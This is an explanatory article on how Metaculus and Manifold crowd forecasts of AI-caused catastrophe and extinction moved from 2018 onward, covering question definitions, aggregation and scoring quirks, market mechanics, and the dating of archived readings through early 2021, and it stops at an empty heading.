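# How crowd forecasts of AI catastrophe moved from 2018 to 2026

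## The questions, the platforms and where past readings come from

Crowd forecasts of AI catastrophe are published probabilities that artificial intelligence will kill a large part or all of humanity. Each combines the judgments of dozens to thousands of people. The longest-running are on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users have answered such questions since 2018. Others are on Manifold, where people bet play money on the answers.

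Estimates built from the main Metaculus questions roughly doubled between mid-2022 and late 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They then fell between 2024 and 2026, while AI systems were improving quickly. Some other questions and markets stayed level or rose a little. Forecasters may have been responding to news of what AI can do or to the amount of media attention to AI danger, or the people doing the forecasting may have changed. Telling these explanations apart requires checking what each question covers, who answers it, and when a given number was displayed on the site.

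### Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin co-founded Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of AI and other technologies. Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the ones that go live. Forecasters enter their probabilities and can revise or withdraw them until the question closes. Metaculus does not consider itself a prediction market, because nobody buys or sells anything on it.

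The site combines the answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Until November 2024 it also maintained the Metaculus prediction, which weighted forecasters by their track record and corrected for calibration. Bots do not count toward either prediction by default.

The forecasters are volunteers who choose their own questions, so they are not a representative sample of the public or of experts. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, and lists AI and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour) among its main subjects. A few hundred people have answered each of the main AI catastrophe questions.

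Forecasters mostly earn points for being right. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, its Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores zero either way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. Entering 80% earns +68 points if the event happens and −132 if it does not, for an expected score of +28. Entering 90% lowers the expected score to +21. Forecasters therefore maximize their expected score by entering the probability they believe.

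That holds when forecasters eventually receive a score, but they can't rely on this for the catastrophe questions. Metaculus pays cash only in tournaments, and the main AI catastrophe questions belong to a question series, which has no prize pool or medals of its own. Metaculus also awards site-wide medals for accuracy, but under the rules in its *Medals FAQ*, a question counts only in a period that contains both its opening and closing dates. A question that opened in 2018 and closes in 2100 would therefore take about eighty years to count towards a medal.

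Extinction questions also reward forecasters for understating the risk, because nobody will be scored if humanity dies out. If humanity survives, a forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance earns about 85 points for entering 10%, but 99.9 for entering 0.1%, the lowest value Metaculus accepts. This probably sways few forecasters, since the gain is only 15 points on one question in 2100. More likely, the long wait gives them little reason to come back and update.

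### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where traders buy shares in Yes or No, and the market price gives the implied probability. Users trade in a currency called mana, which they can buy with real money but cannot withdraw, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains in its guide to both platforms. They can also donate mana to charity. Manifold has also offered a second currency, sweepcash, which traders could exchange for dollars. The person who creates a market usually writes its rules and judges the outcome, so two markets with nearly the same title can differ in their detailed rules.

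Some traders on Manifold are bots. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) described most of them as "boring" programs that buy when a price drops low enough or trade two nearly identical markets against each other. A small move in one market on AI catastrophe can therefore result from bots reacting to a move in another.

The incentive problem is worse on Manifold than on Metaculus. A trader who buys Yes on human extinction can never collect, so anyone trading to earn mana should buy No, whatever they believe. But buying No is also unattractive, because it ties up mana for years that would grow faster elsewhere. The Manifold user scrooge mcduck, in *scrooge mcduck's Shortform*, concluded that these prices are not very informative and "trade more like opinion polls". A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* similarly called them mana-weighted polls.

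Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI-caused extinction is highly likely, tried to get around this with a market on extinction before 2030 that closes in 2027 without a verdict. Traders are in effect betting on where the price will go, and someone who buys Yes early can sell at a profit if others grow more worried. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post comparing the two platforms, found this market at 13% when a plainer one by the user Martin Randall, on AI wiping out humanity by the same year, stood at 5%. The post suggests that the gap may come from the different incentives, or from people who share Yudkowsky's views being more likely to find his market. The prices can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a Manifold price is hard to interpret by itself, and changes within a single market are safer to use than comparisons between markets.

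### What the questions ask

Most of the record comes from the Ragnarök Question Series on Metaculus, which a user called Tamay began in October 2018. It starts with Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which covers a global catastrophe from any cause. The AI question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) opened two days later and gives the AI share, meaning the chance that an AI failure will be the cause if such a catastrophe occurs. The follow-up in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) gives the lethality, meaning the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, kills nearly everyone.

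Three other Metaculus questions address extinction more directly. The oldest and most active is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). The other two, from the summer of 2024, are will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). On Manifold, the relevant markets are Randall's for 2030 and one for 2100 by James Dillard, which appears in Dillard's *Manifold Creator* listing.

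| Question | Platform | Opened | What counts as Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | Metaculus | 11 October 2018 | The human population falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less, by 2100 |
| AI share | Metaculus | 13 October 2018 | Given a global catastrophe, it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)" |
| Lethality | Metaculus | 13 January 2019 | Given an AI catastrophe, it reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years |
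| Human extinction, any cause | Metaculus | 12 November 2017 | No living human remains anywhere by 2100 |
| Extinction after AGI | Metaculus | 22 July 2024 | Humans are extinct five years after the first general AI system, as a separate Metaculus question defines it |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 | Metaculus | 11 August 2024 | Fewer than 5,000 people remain before 2100, through events that AI involvement in the preceding year made possible |
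| AI wipes out humanity by 2030 | Manifold | Unknown | As in the title; Randall's market |
| AI wipes out humanity by 2100 | Manifold | Unknown | As in the title; Dillard's market |

These numbers measure different outcomes, though people often compare them directly. Near-extinction, in the Ragnarök sense, leaves up to 5% of humanity alive, or about 400 million people today, while extinction leaves nobody. On another Metaculus question, the 44 people who answered put the chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population dropping below 400 million at 22%. So a crowd can give near-extinction several percent and extinction about 1% without contradiction.

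The extinction question defines a human as a biological creature that descends by live birth from the people of about 2000, or that could have children with them. The Manifold market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* borrows this definition, and a commenter there pointed out that the market would resolve Yes if all of humanity had turned itself into software.

The tests of causation differ too. The AI share requires a catastrophe that results *principally* from deploying an AI system. The 5,000-people question uses a "but for" test, which is met if the event would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the year before. A pandemic that terrorists start with a virus they could not have designed without an AI model would easily pass the second test, but whether it passes the first is debatable. The threshold of 5,000 is close to extinction but short of it. *Probability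 of AI-Caused Disaster* compares it with a median estimate of 4,169 individuals for the smallest population that lets a wild species survive.

### Multiplying the answers

No question in the Ragnarök series gives the chance of an AI catastrophe outright. To get it one multiplies:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × AI share

P(near-extinction from AI) = P(AI catastrophe) × lethality

In an example with invented round numbers, a global catastrophe has a 20% chance. If AI would cause 50% of such catastrophes (the AI share) and 40% of the AI-caused ones would kill nearly everyone (the lethality), then an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance and near-extinction from AI has a 4% chance.

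For one person with consistent beliefs, the rule is close to exact because each answer takes the previous event as given. It does assume at most one catastrophe in the century, so it excludes a nuclear war in 2030 followed by an AI disaster in 2060. The product is also sensitive to fairly modest changes in the answers. Raising each of the three invented numbers by a quarter, to 25%, 62.5% and 50%, nearly doubles the chance of near-extinction, from 4% to 7.8%.

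A crowd is not one person, and this is where the product becomes fragile. Here are three more invented forecasters:

| | Global catastrophe | AI share | That person's own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Median | 30% | 50% | 5% |

The median forecaster in this crowd puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives 15%, which none of the three forecasters believes. If C, who finds the AI scenario far-fetched, answers the first question but skips the second, the median AI share rises to 70% and the product to 21%, even though nobody has changed their opinion.

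Some forecasters skip questions. Around early 2025, 384 forecasters had answered the question on the AI share and 241 the one on lethality. The parallel question about nanotechnology in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) had 175. The people who go on to the lethality question are probably those who find an AI catastrophe easiest to imagine, though the page copies do not identify them. Opinions also vary widely, so it matters more who answers. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that the middle half of forecasters on the AI share ranged from 15% to 75%. The crowd's answers also do not have to add up to 100%, and at one point its shares for seven possible causes of a global catastrophe totalled 132%.

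A commenter on *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* multiplied five Metaculus answers, starting from the arrival of a weak form of AGI, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade. The direct Metaculus question stood at 1.4% for the whole century. This calculation was less rigorous than the Ragnarök one because several of the questions were not conditional on the ones before them. The commenter warned that the answers were correlated and that Metaculus forecasts on extinction contradict one another. Changes in an implied probability are informative if the same kinds of people keep answering all the component questions, but its level is much less reliable.

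### How to date a reading

The best record would be Metaculus' own. Every question page has a chart of the community prediction that can go back to the opening day, and Metaculus (2023) launched an interface for programmers with aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. Its guide describes a download for each question that gives the date, value and number of forecasters at every step of the forecast's history. This would settle nearly every problem of dating, but each request needs a personal access token, and a token may not be enough. lsabor (2026), in *Issue/4466/api access/manual testing*, a draft addition to Metaculus' software, tests that the community prediction stays hidden from accounts with restricted access. Researchers have also published bulk files for training forecasting models, such as *forecasting_raw*, which includes a file from each platform. There is no known open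 copy of the full history of the Ragnarök questions, so their past readings have to come from two kinds of partial record.

One source of past readings is the dated post, in which somebody recorded the forecasts on a known day. The date is reliable, but writers did not always copy the same number. Some tallies from 2022 and 2023 used the Metaculus prediction, which was far lower on these questions than the community prediction, so joining the two into one line would show a jump that never happened.

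The other kind is a copy of a question page stored by a web archive or search engine. A copy usually shows the community prediction and the number of forecasters. It also has a storage date, which can be far from the date of the reading. One copy of the lethality question, from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, has a storage date of October 2025 and a community prediction of 68%. But the news headlines that Metaculus displayed beside the question are from 9 and 10 October 2024, so the reading dates from that autumn. A copy of Tamay's all-cause question, with headlines from August 2025, lists lethality at 22%. The prediction therefore fell from 68% to 22% between the two readings, whereas the storage date would make it appear to have tripled in two months.

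Headlines give only a copy's earliest possible date, since a page can go on showing old news. The number of forecasters also helps date a copy, because it counts everyone who has ever answered and should only go up. The 68% copy had 226 forecasters, fewer than any other known copy of that question, which supports the early date. For the AI share, the count rises from 368 in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, next to headlines from September 2024, through 380, 384 and 433, to 468 in the copy of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* stored in June 2026.

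Forecaster and comment counts occasionally fail to show which copy of a page is later. One copy of jzima's extinction question has 371 comments and about 1,800 forecasters, while another has 374 comments and about 1,700 forecasters. The second copy is later by comment count but earlier by forecaster count. The forecast can also change while the forecaster count stays the same. Two copies of the all-cause question both show 413 forecasters, but the forecast is 33% in one and 35% in the other. The order of copies is most reliable when the headlines, the forecaster count and the comment count agree.

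Some past readings come from saved copies of other questions' pages, where Metaculus lists similar questions with their current values. For example, a copy of *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) preserves a lethality of 26% from 299 forecasters. These lists fill some gaps in the record, but they usually omit the spread of opinion and sometimes the number of forecasters. The values are also rounded. Recent copies show the extinction question at 1%, which could mean anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, so the forecast could more than double without changing the displayed figure.

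The record is still uneven. Most copies with both a forecaster count and usable headlines date from September 2024 or later, and most earlier readings depend on someone having posted the numbers at the time. The opening dates and full price histories of the two Manifold markets are missing, as is the fine print of Dillard's market. Readings are also often months apart. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in AI development eight days later. Comparing a reading from before that month with one from after it cannot show whether forecasters were responding to the release or the letter.

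## How a crowd forecast can change when no forecaster changes their mind

The community prediction depends on when people last forecast as well as on what they think, so it can move even if nobody changes their mind. Manifold prices depend on how much mana each trader puts in, so they can also move without a change of opinion.

### The recency-weighted median

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median, which is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, pass half of their total. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same exponential weights but numbers each person's successive forecasts, which does not match Metaculus'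 own description.

Suppose nine people have answered a question and three newcomers then arrive with mostly higher forecasts:

| Order, oldest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 6% | 1% | 10% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 15% | 4% | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Weight | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 27.6 | 31.9 |

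The weights of the first nine add up to 91.9. The forecasts from 1% to 4% account for 40.0 of that, and the 5% forecast takes the total past half, so the site shows 5%. With the newcomers, the weights add up to 175.0, and the running total passes half at the 12% forecast. The published number rises from 5% to 12%, though none of the original nine updated their forecasts. An unweighted median would have risen from 5% to 7%.

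Real questions have hundreds of forecasters, but the newest forecasts still carry most of the weight. With 400 standing forecasts, the newest 20 have about 41% of the weight, the newest 26 have half, and the oldest 300 together have about 6%. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N people have to forecast or update to change the crowd forecast substantially. For the question on the AI share, which has had around 400 forecasters, that is about 20 people.

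Existing forecasters can also change the community prediction without changing their own forecasts. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that resubmits a person's old forecast as a new one. Suppose the three newcomers never arrive, but the three most worried of the original nine, at 8%, 10% and 15%, each press the button. Their forecasts become the most recent, and the community prediction rises from 5% to 8%.

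A crowd forecast can also change when forecasters withdraw. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction drops to 50% when the one at 60% withdraws. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically after 10% of a question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews them or changes the setting. The site posted a notice of changes to this feature on 18 June 2025, according to its news listing. For a question that runs from 2018 to 2100, 10% is about eight years, so the default would only begin to remove the oldest forecasts in late 2026. Automatic withdrawal therefore probably explains little of the fall between 2024 and 2026, unless Metaculus applied a shorter limit to old forecasts.

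When the site removes old forecasts, it renumbers the rest, which changes their weights. If the oldest 200 of 400 forecasts lapsed, the newest 20 would go from 41% of the weight to 54%. The lapsed forecasts had held almost no weight, so nearly all of that gain would come from the other 180 that remain. The crowd forecast would also become more sensitive to the next new forecast.

### Splitting a change into parts

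Any change in a crowd forecast has three possible sources. People who were already there can revise their forecasts, people can enter or leave (turnover), and the weights of those who stay can change. For a weighted mean, these add up exactly to the total. With weights expressed as shares of 100%:

Revision = the sum, over everyone present at both dates, of (average of old and new weight) × (change in forecast)

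Turnover = the sum, over newcomers, of weight × (forecast − old mean), minus the same sum over leavers

Reweighting = the sum, over everyone present at both dates, of (change in weight) × (average of old and new forecast − old mean)

In the example with three newcomers, turnover alone raises the weighted mean from 6.3% to 13.5%. If the three most worried forecasters reaffirm their forecasts instead, reweighting alone raises the mean from 6.3% to about 8%.

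The community prediction is a median, though, and how much of a median's change we attribute to revision or turnover can depend on which we count first. Suppose three equally weighted forecasters are at 2%, 4% and 10%. The one at 4% revises to 12%, the one at 10% leaves, and a newcomer arrives at 3%. The median falls from 4% to 3%. If we count the revision first, it raises the median by six points and turnover then lowers it by seven. If we count turnover first, it lowers the median by one point and the revision has no effect. For the mean, revision adds 2.7 points and turnover subtracts 2.3 in either order.

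The share of a change in the median attributed to each cause can depend on the order in which the causes are counted, because a median responds only to forecasts near the middle, and which forecasts those are depends on the changes already counted. An analyst can average over the possible orders, but the resulting split is a convention. On Metaculus, the effects of revisions and changes in weight also overlap, because a revised forecast becomes the most recent and gains weight.

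Doing this for a real question requires each person's forecasts, but the public history gives only the crowd's number and a count of forecasters. The count can still help a little. Two copies of the all-cause question show different crowd forecasts but the same number of forecasters, so no new person caused the difference. Somebody revised, reaffirmed or withdrew a forecast, or a former forecaster came back.

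The scoring rules give forecasters little reason to keep their answers current. Metaculus averages each score over a question's whole lifetime, so one year's forecast on an 82-year question counts for about 1.2% of the total. Someone who entered 5% and now believes 10% would expect to lose about 0.04 points by waiting a year to update.

Forecasters who return to a question often do so because it has become popular. Metaculus sorts questions by activity by default, so new comments and forecasts push a question up the page, where more people see it. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forecaster admits that they are slow to update on topics they rarely follow, and that they update when a question reaches the front page, usually towards the crowd. A burst of interest can therefore give most of the weight in the crowd forecast to the people who forecast that week. If later visitors move towards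 the number they see, a jump that newcomers caused can persist.

### The Metaculus prediction

The Metaculus prediction weighted forecasters by their track record. It also extremised their estimates, meaning it pushed them away from 50% to correct for human biases, as Metaculus explains in a post on its AI forecasts. The full formula is proprietary.

The Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from all causes by 2100 using community predictions, but 3.66% using Metaculus predictions. This 3.3-fold difference is larger than the rough doubling between mid-2022 and late 2023, so mixing the two aggregates could create or erase the whole trend.

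Extremising alone could produce a gap of about this size. A common method raises the odds to a power, and with a power of 1.5 an estimate of 12% falls to 4.8%. This is only a rough guide, because Metaculus adjusted the answer to each question separately before anyone multiplied them, and would have raised any answer above 50%. The forecasters with the best records may also have been less worried than the rest. How much of the gap came from each cause is hard to tell without the formula and the individual forecasts.

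Past accuracy also doesn't settle whether to prefer the Metaculus prediction or the community prediction. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. According to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the scores across all questions are 0.122 and 0.127, and the difference can be larger in some categories, including AI. The Metaculus prediction had a clearer advantage a year before questions resolved, at 0.111 against 0.145.

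Using only the best forecasters does not reliably make a forecast more accurate. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* compared the community prediction with small groups of accomplished forecasters. According to Halawi and colleagues' summary, the whole crowd consistently beat the top 5, the top 10 and so on up to the top 30. All this evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody knows whether it applies to forecasts about 2100. For tracking change, using the same aggregate throughout matters more than choosing the better one.

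### Rounding near 1%

On the question about human extinction from any cause, rounding to whole percents can hide a doubling or exaggerate a small change. If the forecast rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, an increase of one seventh, the displayed figure would change from 1% to 2%, and someone comparing the two copies of the page would report that the risk had doubled.

Forecasters also cannot enter a probability below 0.1%, so someone who thinks extinction has a one in 10,000 chance could raise that estimate tenfold without changing their answer.

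Rounding affects the implied probabilities from the Ragnarök series much less, because most of the answers multiplied to produce them are well above 10%. An error of half a point on a 30% answer changes the product by less than 2%. Multiplying the answers has bigger problems, mainly that different people answer the different questions.

### How a Manifold price moves

On Manifold, a program called an automated market maker sets the price. Halawi and colleagues describe it as a variant of a constant-product market maker. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of Yes and No shares, and the price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total. With 1,900 Yes shares and 100 No shares, the price is 5%. A trader who bets 100 mana on Yes adds 100 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out Yes shares until the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares is back to 190,000.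 The pool now holds 950 Yes shares and 200 No shares, and the price is 17%.

With ten times as many shares in the pool, the same bet would move the price from 5% to only 6%. The effect of a bet therefore depends on the size of the pool, and Kendiukhov noted that many markets on AI doom are not very liquid. A few traders with large balances can set the price in such a market if nobody spends enough mana to push it back. In 2023 a Manifold employee said that the main concern about the accuracy of a market on AI wiping out humanity was one trader's large holding of Yes shares.

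A few traders can determine a market's price. In May 2023, one market asked whether another well-known statement on AI risk would come out by the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was about to publish one, and several traders knew. Early on, bets of around 300 mana, worth about $3, caused visible spikes in the price. Some of the traders who knew later agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. The price stayed near 50% even though people with good information thought the answer was almost certainly Yes.

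Traders usually have a reason to correct a wrong price, but the reward is small in markets that settle years later. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that a market on extinction from any cause was priced below one on extinction by AI alone, though no consistent forecaster could think the first less likely. The commenter blamed the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story likelier than a general one. But suppose the prices were 3% and 5%. A trader could buy Yes on extinction from any cause for 3 mana and No on extinction by AI for 95, and would collect 100 if humanity survived. Few traders would tie up 98 mana until 2030 for a profit of 2.

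### Payouts and scores after an extinction

A Yes share on extinction can never pay out, but its price stays above zero because some people trade on what they believe and others expect to sell to them. The price is probably still below the crowd's actual estimate.

This bias distorts the price's level more than its proportional change. Suppose the price is always 40% of what traders believe. If their belief doubles from 10% to 20%, the price also doubles, from 4% to 8%, although both prices are too low. But if the ratio falls from 40% to 20% over the same period, the price stays at 4% and the doubling disappears. An analyst who wants to use the change therefore has to ask whether the bias varied.

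A prediction market's forecast can fall as its deadline approaches, even without any news about AI. In a market on extinction before 2030, a No share that costs 95 mana pays 100 at the end. Bought in early 2023, it returns about 0.7% a year, but bought in early 2029, it returns 5.3%. Profit-seeking traders therefore have more reason to buy No as the deadline approaches, which lowers the market's probability of extinction. The true probability also tends to fall, since less time remains for extinction to happen. Both effects are much weaker in a market that runs to 2100.

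Markets on smaller disasters have a milder form of the same problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* pays out if many people die and the site survives. A commenter there argued that an AI that killed more than 5% of humans would probably kill everyone, so the market covers only the narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle bets.

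Yudkowsky's market deals with the payout problem by cancelling in 2027. Cancelling a Manifold market reverses its trades, so profits are temporary, but until then traders can use them for other bets. A trader who expects a frightening news story can buy Yes before it appears and sell afterwards, without believing in the risk. The market is therefore a reasonable gauge of where traders expect opinion to go, but it is hard to tell from the price whether new evidence or new attention moved it.

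Another way around the payout problem is to pay the pessimist first. Econlib (2017) records a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Caplan gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. For someone who would otherwise borrow at that rate, it breaks even with no chance of doom. At a real rate of 2%, the break-even chance is about 35%. Because the break-even chance depends on the borrowing rate, the bet doesn't reveal a single probability, and one bet between two people can't show how forecasts changed over time.

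The equivalent worry on Metaculus is about points, and forecasters have joked about entering the lowest possible number on the extinction question. One forum user took the jokes seriously enough to warn others against relying on the site's long-term forecasts. Another replied that by 2100, forecasters will almost certainly be dead, Metaculus will be gone, or they will no longer care about their score. A third gave rough estimates of a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that they still care. The chance of all three is about one in 10,000, which would make the 15 points from entering 0.1% instead of 10% worth about a thousandth of a point.

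The reply is convincing for 2100 but less so for questions that could resolve within a decade. Forecasters also face the temptation on the lethality question. Metaculus normally annuls a question when its premise turns out false, so this one would be scored only after an AI catastrophe, and people would most likely be alive to score it if the catastrophe had stopped short of near-extinction. Forecasters who wanted points would therefore answer close to zero. The community prediction was 68% in autumn 2024, so few of the forecasters who held most of the weight at that time can have been doing this.

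## October 2018 to October 2022: the first questions and GPT-3

The earliest known figures for any of these questions are from 3 July 2019, nine months after the Ragnarök series began. Metaculus forecasters then gave human extinction by 2100, from any cause, a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8%. Aird (2020) lists both figures in a database of existential risk estimates. The gap between them suggests that a small number of forecasters were very worried. If nine in ten people had entered 1%, the rest would have had to average 71% to produce that mean. The median can stay at 1% even as such a minority grows considerably.

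Expert estimates of the existential risk from AI varied widely, so the crowd had no consensus to copy. Those in Aird's database range from 0.05%, by James Fodor, to 50%, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk at about 10% for the next hundred years.

Tamay Besiroglu published *Ragnarök series*, a summary of the Ragnarök results, on 15 October 2019. It updated an earlier analysis with a larger set of predictions and covered the likelihood and severity of each kind of catastrophe. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a forum post from September 2022, linked to this summary and gave the Metaculus estimate as 2 to 2.5%. The figure may date from 2019, but Besiroglu could have updated the summary before the comment was written. The commenter did not specify whether the estimate was for an AI catastrophe or for near-extinction.

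### When would the odds halve or double?

In November 2018, Metaculus (2018) also asked users whether the site would still predict in 2040 that AI poses a global catastrophic risk. The crowd put the probability at 74% in early 2021 and at 85% in a later copy with 145 forecasters.

A second question of this kind produced the best evidence of how much forecasts of AI catastrophe moved before GPT-3. Metaculus (2019) asked when the community prediction's odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would halve or double from their value on 21 August 2019. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. From a starting probability of 5%, the odds double when the probability rises to 9.5% and halve when it falls to 2.6%.

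Only 26 people answered. Their median date was 11 November 2022, and the middle half of their forecast ran from September 2020 to December 2029. The question resolved at 1 March 2020, after just over six months, although the crowd had given less than a one in four chance to a date that early.

The question's page doesn't show where the odds started or which way they moved. The next reliably dated AI figures are from 2021, and they don't show the direction either, because the odds could have moved back by then.

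Whichever direction the odds moved, they did so before GPT-3. The largest news about language models in those months was probably OpenAI's release of the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor, in November 2019. The release may have worried some forecasters, but ordinary noise could also have moved the odds this far. The 2019 question presumably relied on the all-cause answer multiplied by the AI share. If the all-cause answer rose from 20% to 28% and the AI share from 25% to 35%, the odds would more than double. A few forecasters could cause that change. Even in early 2021, when the AI share question had 244 forecasts, Metaculus' rule of thumb implies that about 16 people could have moved it substantially.

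The estimates built from the main questions also roughly doubled between mid-2022 and late 2023. The 2019 question shows that a move of about that size could happen without a release on the scale of GPT-3 or ChatGPT, but its test was easier to meet. It resolved as soon as the odds reached either threshold, even if they returned the next day, whereas the later doubling is a difference between readings more than a year apart. A number that drifts at random is about twice as likely to reach a distant threshold at some point in a period as to be beyond it at the end, so the later doubling is somewhat harder to dismiss as noise.

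### The first forum table and GPT-3

The first full set of AI figures with a reliable date comes from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tamay multiplied the answers to the Ragnarök questions and put the results in a table. Tamay later replaced the table twice, and the current version of the post lists an older set of numbers as the estimates "when I first posted this (19 Jun 2022)".

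That date is wrong. The post went up on 10 February 2021 and readers were commenting on it the next day. On 19 June 2022, Tamay left a comment announcing an update "by request". The original numbers survive because the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into speech, made an episode from Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* before the update:

| Cause | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 |
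|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 0.29% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 4.18% | 0.17% |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.99% | 1.88% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.02% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% | Not given |

The episode has no date, but the comments help date its numbers. On 4 May 2021 a reader, Benjamin Todd, added up the individual risks and got about 14%. This matches the podcast version, where the risks come to 13.85% if they are independent, better than the June 2022 version, where they come to less than 10%. The podcast table was therefore on the page by early May 2021. Nothing suggests that Tamay edited it between February and May, so 10 February 2021 is the most likely date. The number of predictions also fits, since it is nearly 2,000 in the podcast text and over 3,000 in the later version of the post.

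AI was the third most likely cause of a global catastrophe in this table, but it accounted for about four fifths of the chance of near-extinction. The figures imply that an AI catastrophe would have a 47% chance of killing nearly everyone, compared with 7% for a nuclear one and 4% for a biological one.

The figures in the table are Metaculus predictions. The community predictions at about that time were 24% for a global catastrophe, 22% for the AI share and 51% for lethality. Multiplying the first two gives a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives a 2.7% chance of near-extinction from AI. These are about a third and two fifths higher, respectively, than the figures in the table.

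OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent prose and simple code from a short prompt, on 28 May 2020. Only the question on extinction from any cause has reliable readings from both before and after the paper, in 2019 and early 2021. The median was 1% both times, which rules out a large jump, although rounding could hide a smaller one. A change in opinion about AI could also be hard to see in a question that covers every cause of extinction.

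The only possible earlier figure for AI itself is the 2 to 2.5% that the commenter took from the 2019 summary. If it was a 2019 estimate of near-extinction, it lies between the two early 2021 figures, 1.88% and 2.7%, so there is no sign of a jump. If it was an estimate of catastrophe, the forecast chance of catastrophe had roughly doubled by early 2021. But the odds had already halved or doubled once before GPT-3 came out, so a second change of that size would be weak evidence that forecasters were reacting to GPT-3.

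GPT-3 did not start a lasting rise in the forecasts. By June 2022, the Metaculus predictions had fallen to 3.06% for an AI catastrophe and 1.56% for near-extinction.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 was spreading quickly outside China when the halve-or-double question resolved on 1 March 2020. The pandemic could have changed the implied chance of an AI catastrophe even if nobody was thinking about AI.

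Suppose forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe at 20% and AI's share of that risk at 25%, which implies a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. A pandemic then convinces them that disease adds five percentage points to the total risk. If they update both forecasts consistently, the chance of a global catastrophe rises to 25%, the AI share falls to 20%, and the product is still 5%. If they update only the all-cause forecast, the product rises to 6.25%, and if they update only the AI share, it falls to 4%. These changes are fairly small. To double the odds of an AI catastrophe by itself, the all-cause forecast would have had to rise from 20% to about 38%.

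There is no sign that it went that high and stayed there. Todd's comment on Tamay's post gives the community prediction for a global catastrophe as 24% in May 2021, more than a year into the pandemic. That is lower than the 33% to 35% in copies of the question from recent years, but without a reading from before 2020, we can't tell whether 24% was itself a rise. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, so some forecasters may have become more worried about a worse virus, while others may have been reassured by how quickly vaccines arrived.

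The first forum table had no row for natural pandemics, so forecasters could account for them only in the all-cause question. A Metaculus employee wrote in May 2021 that the Metaculus prediction for that question was below the community's 24% but above the 14% total for the listed causes. The amount above 14% could cover natural pandemics and anything else the table omitted.

The biotechnology estimate tied for first place in early 2021 and had nearly halved by June 2022. The estimate for nuclear war fell even further over the same period, despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A general decline in the all-cause answer, which feeds into every row, would explain both drops better than fading fears of a pandemic.

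### The state of opinion before ChatGPT

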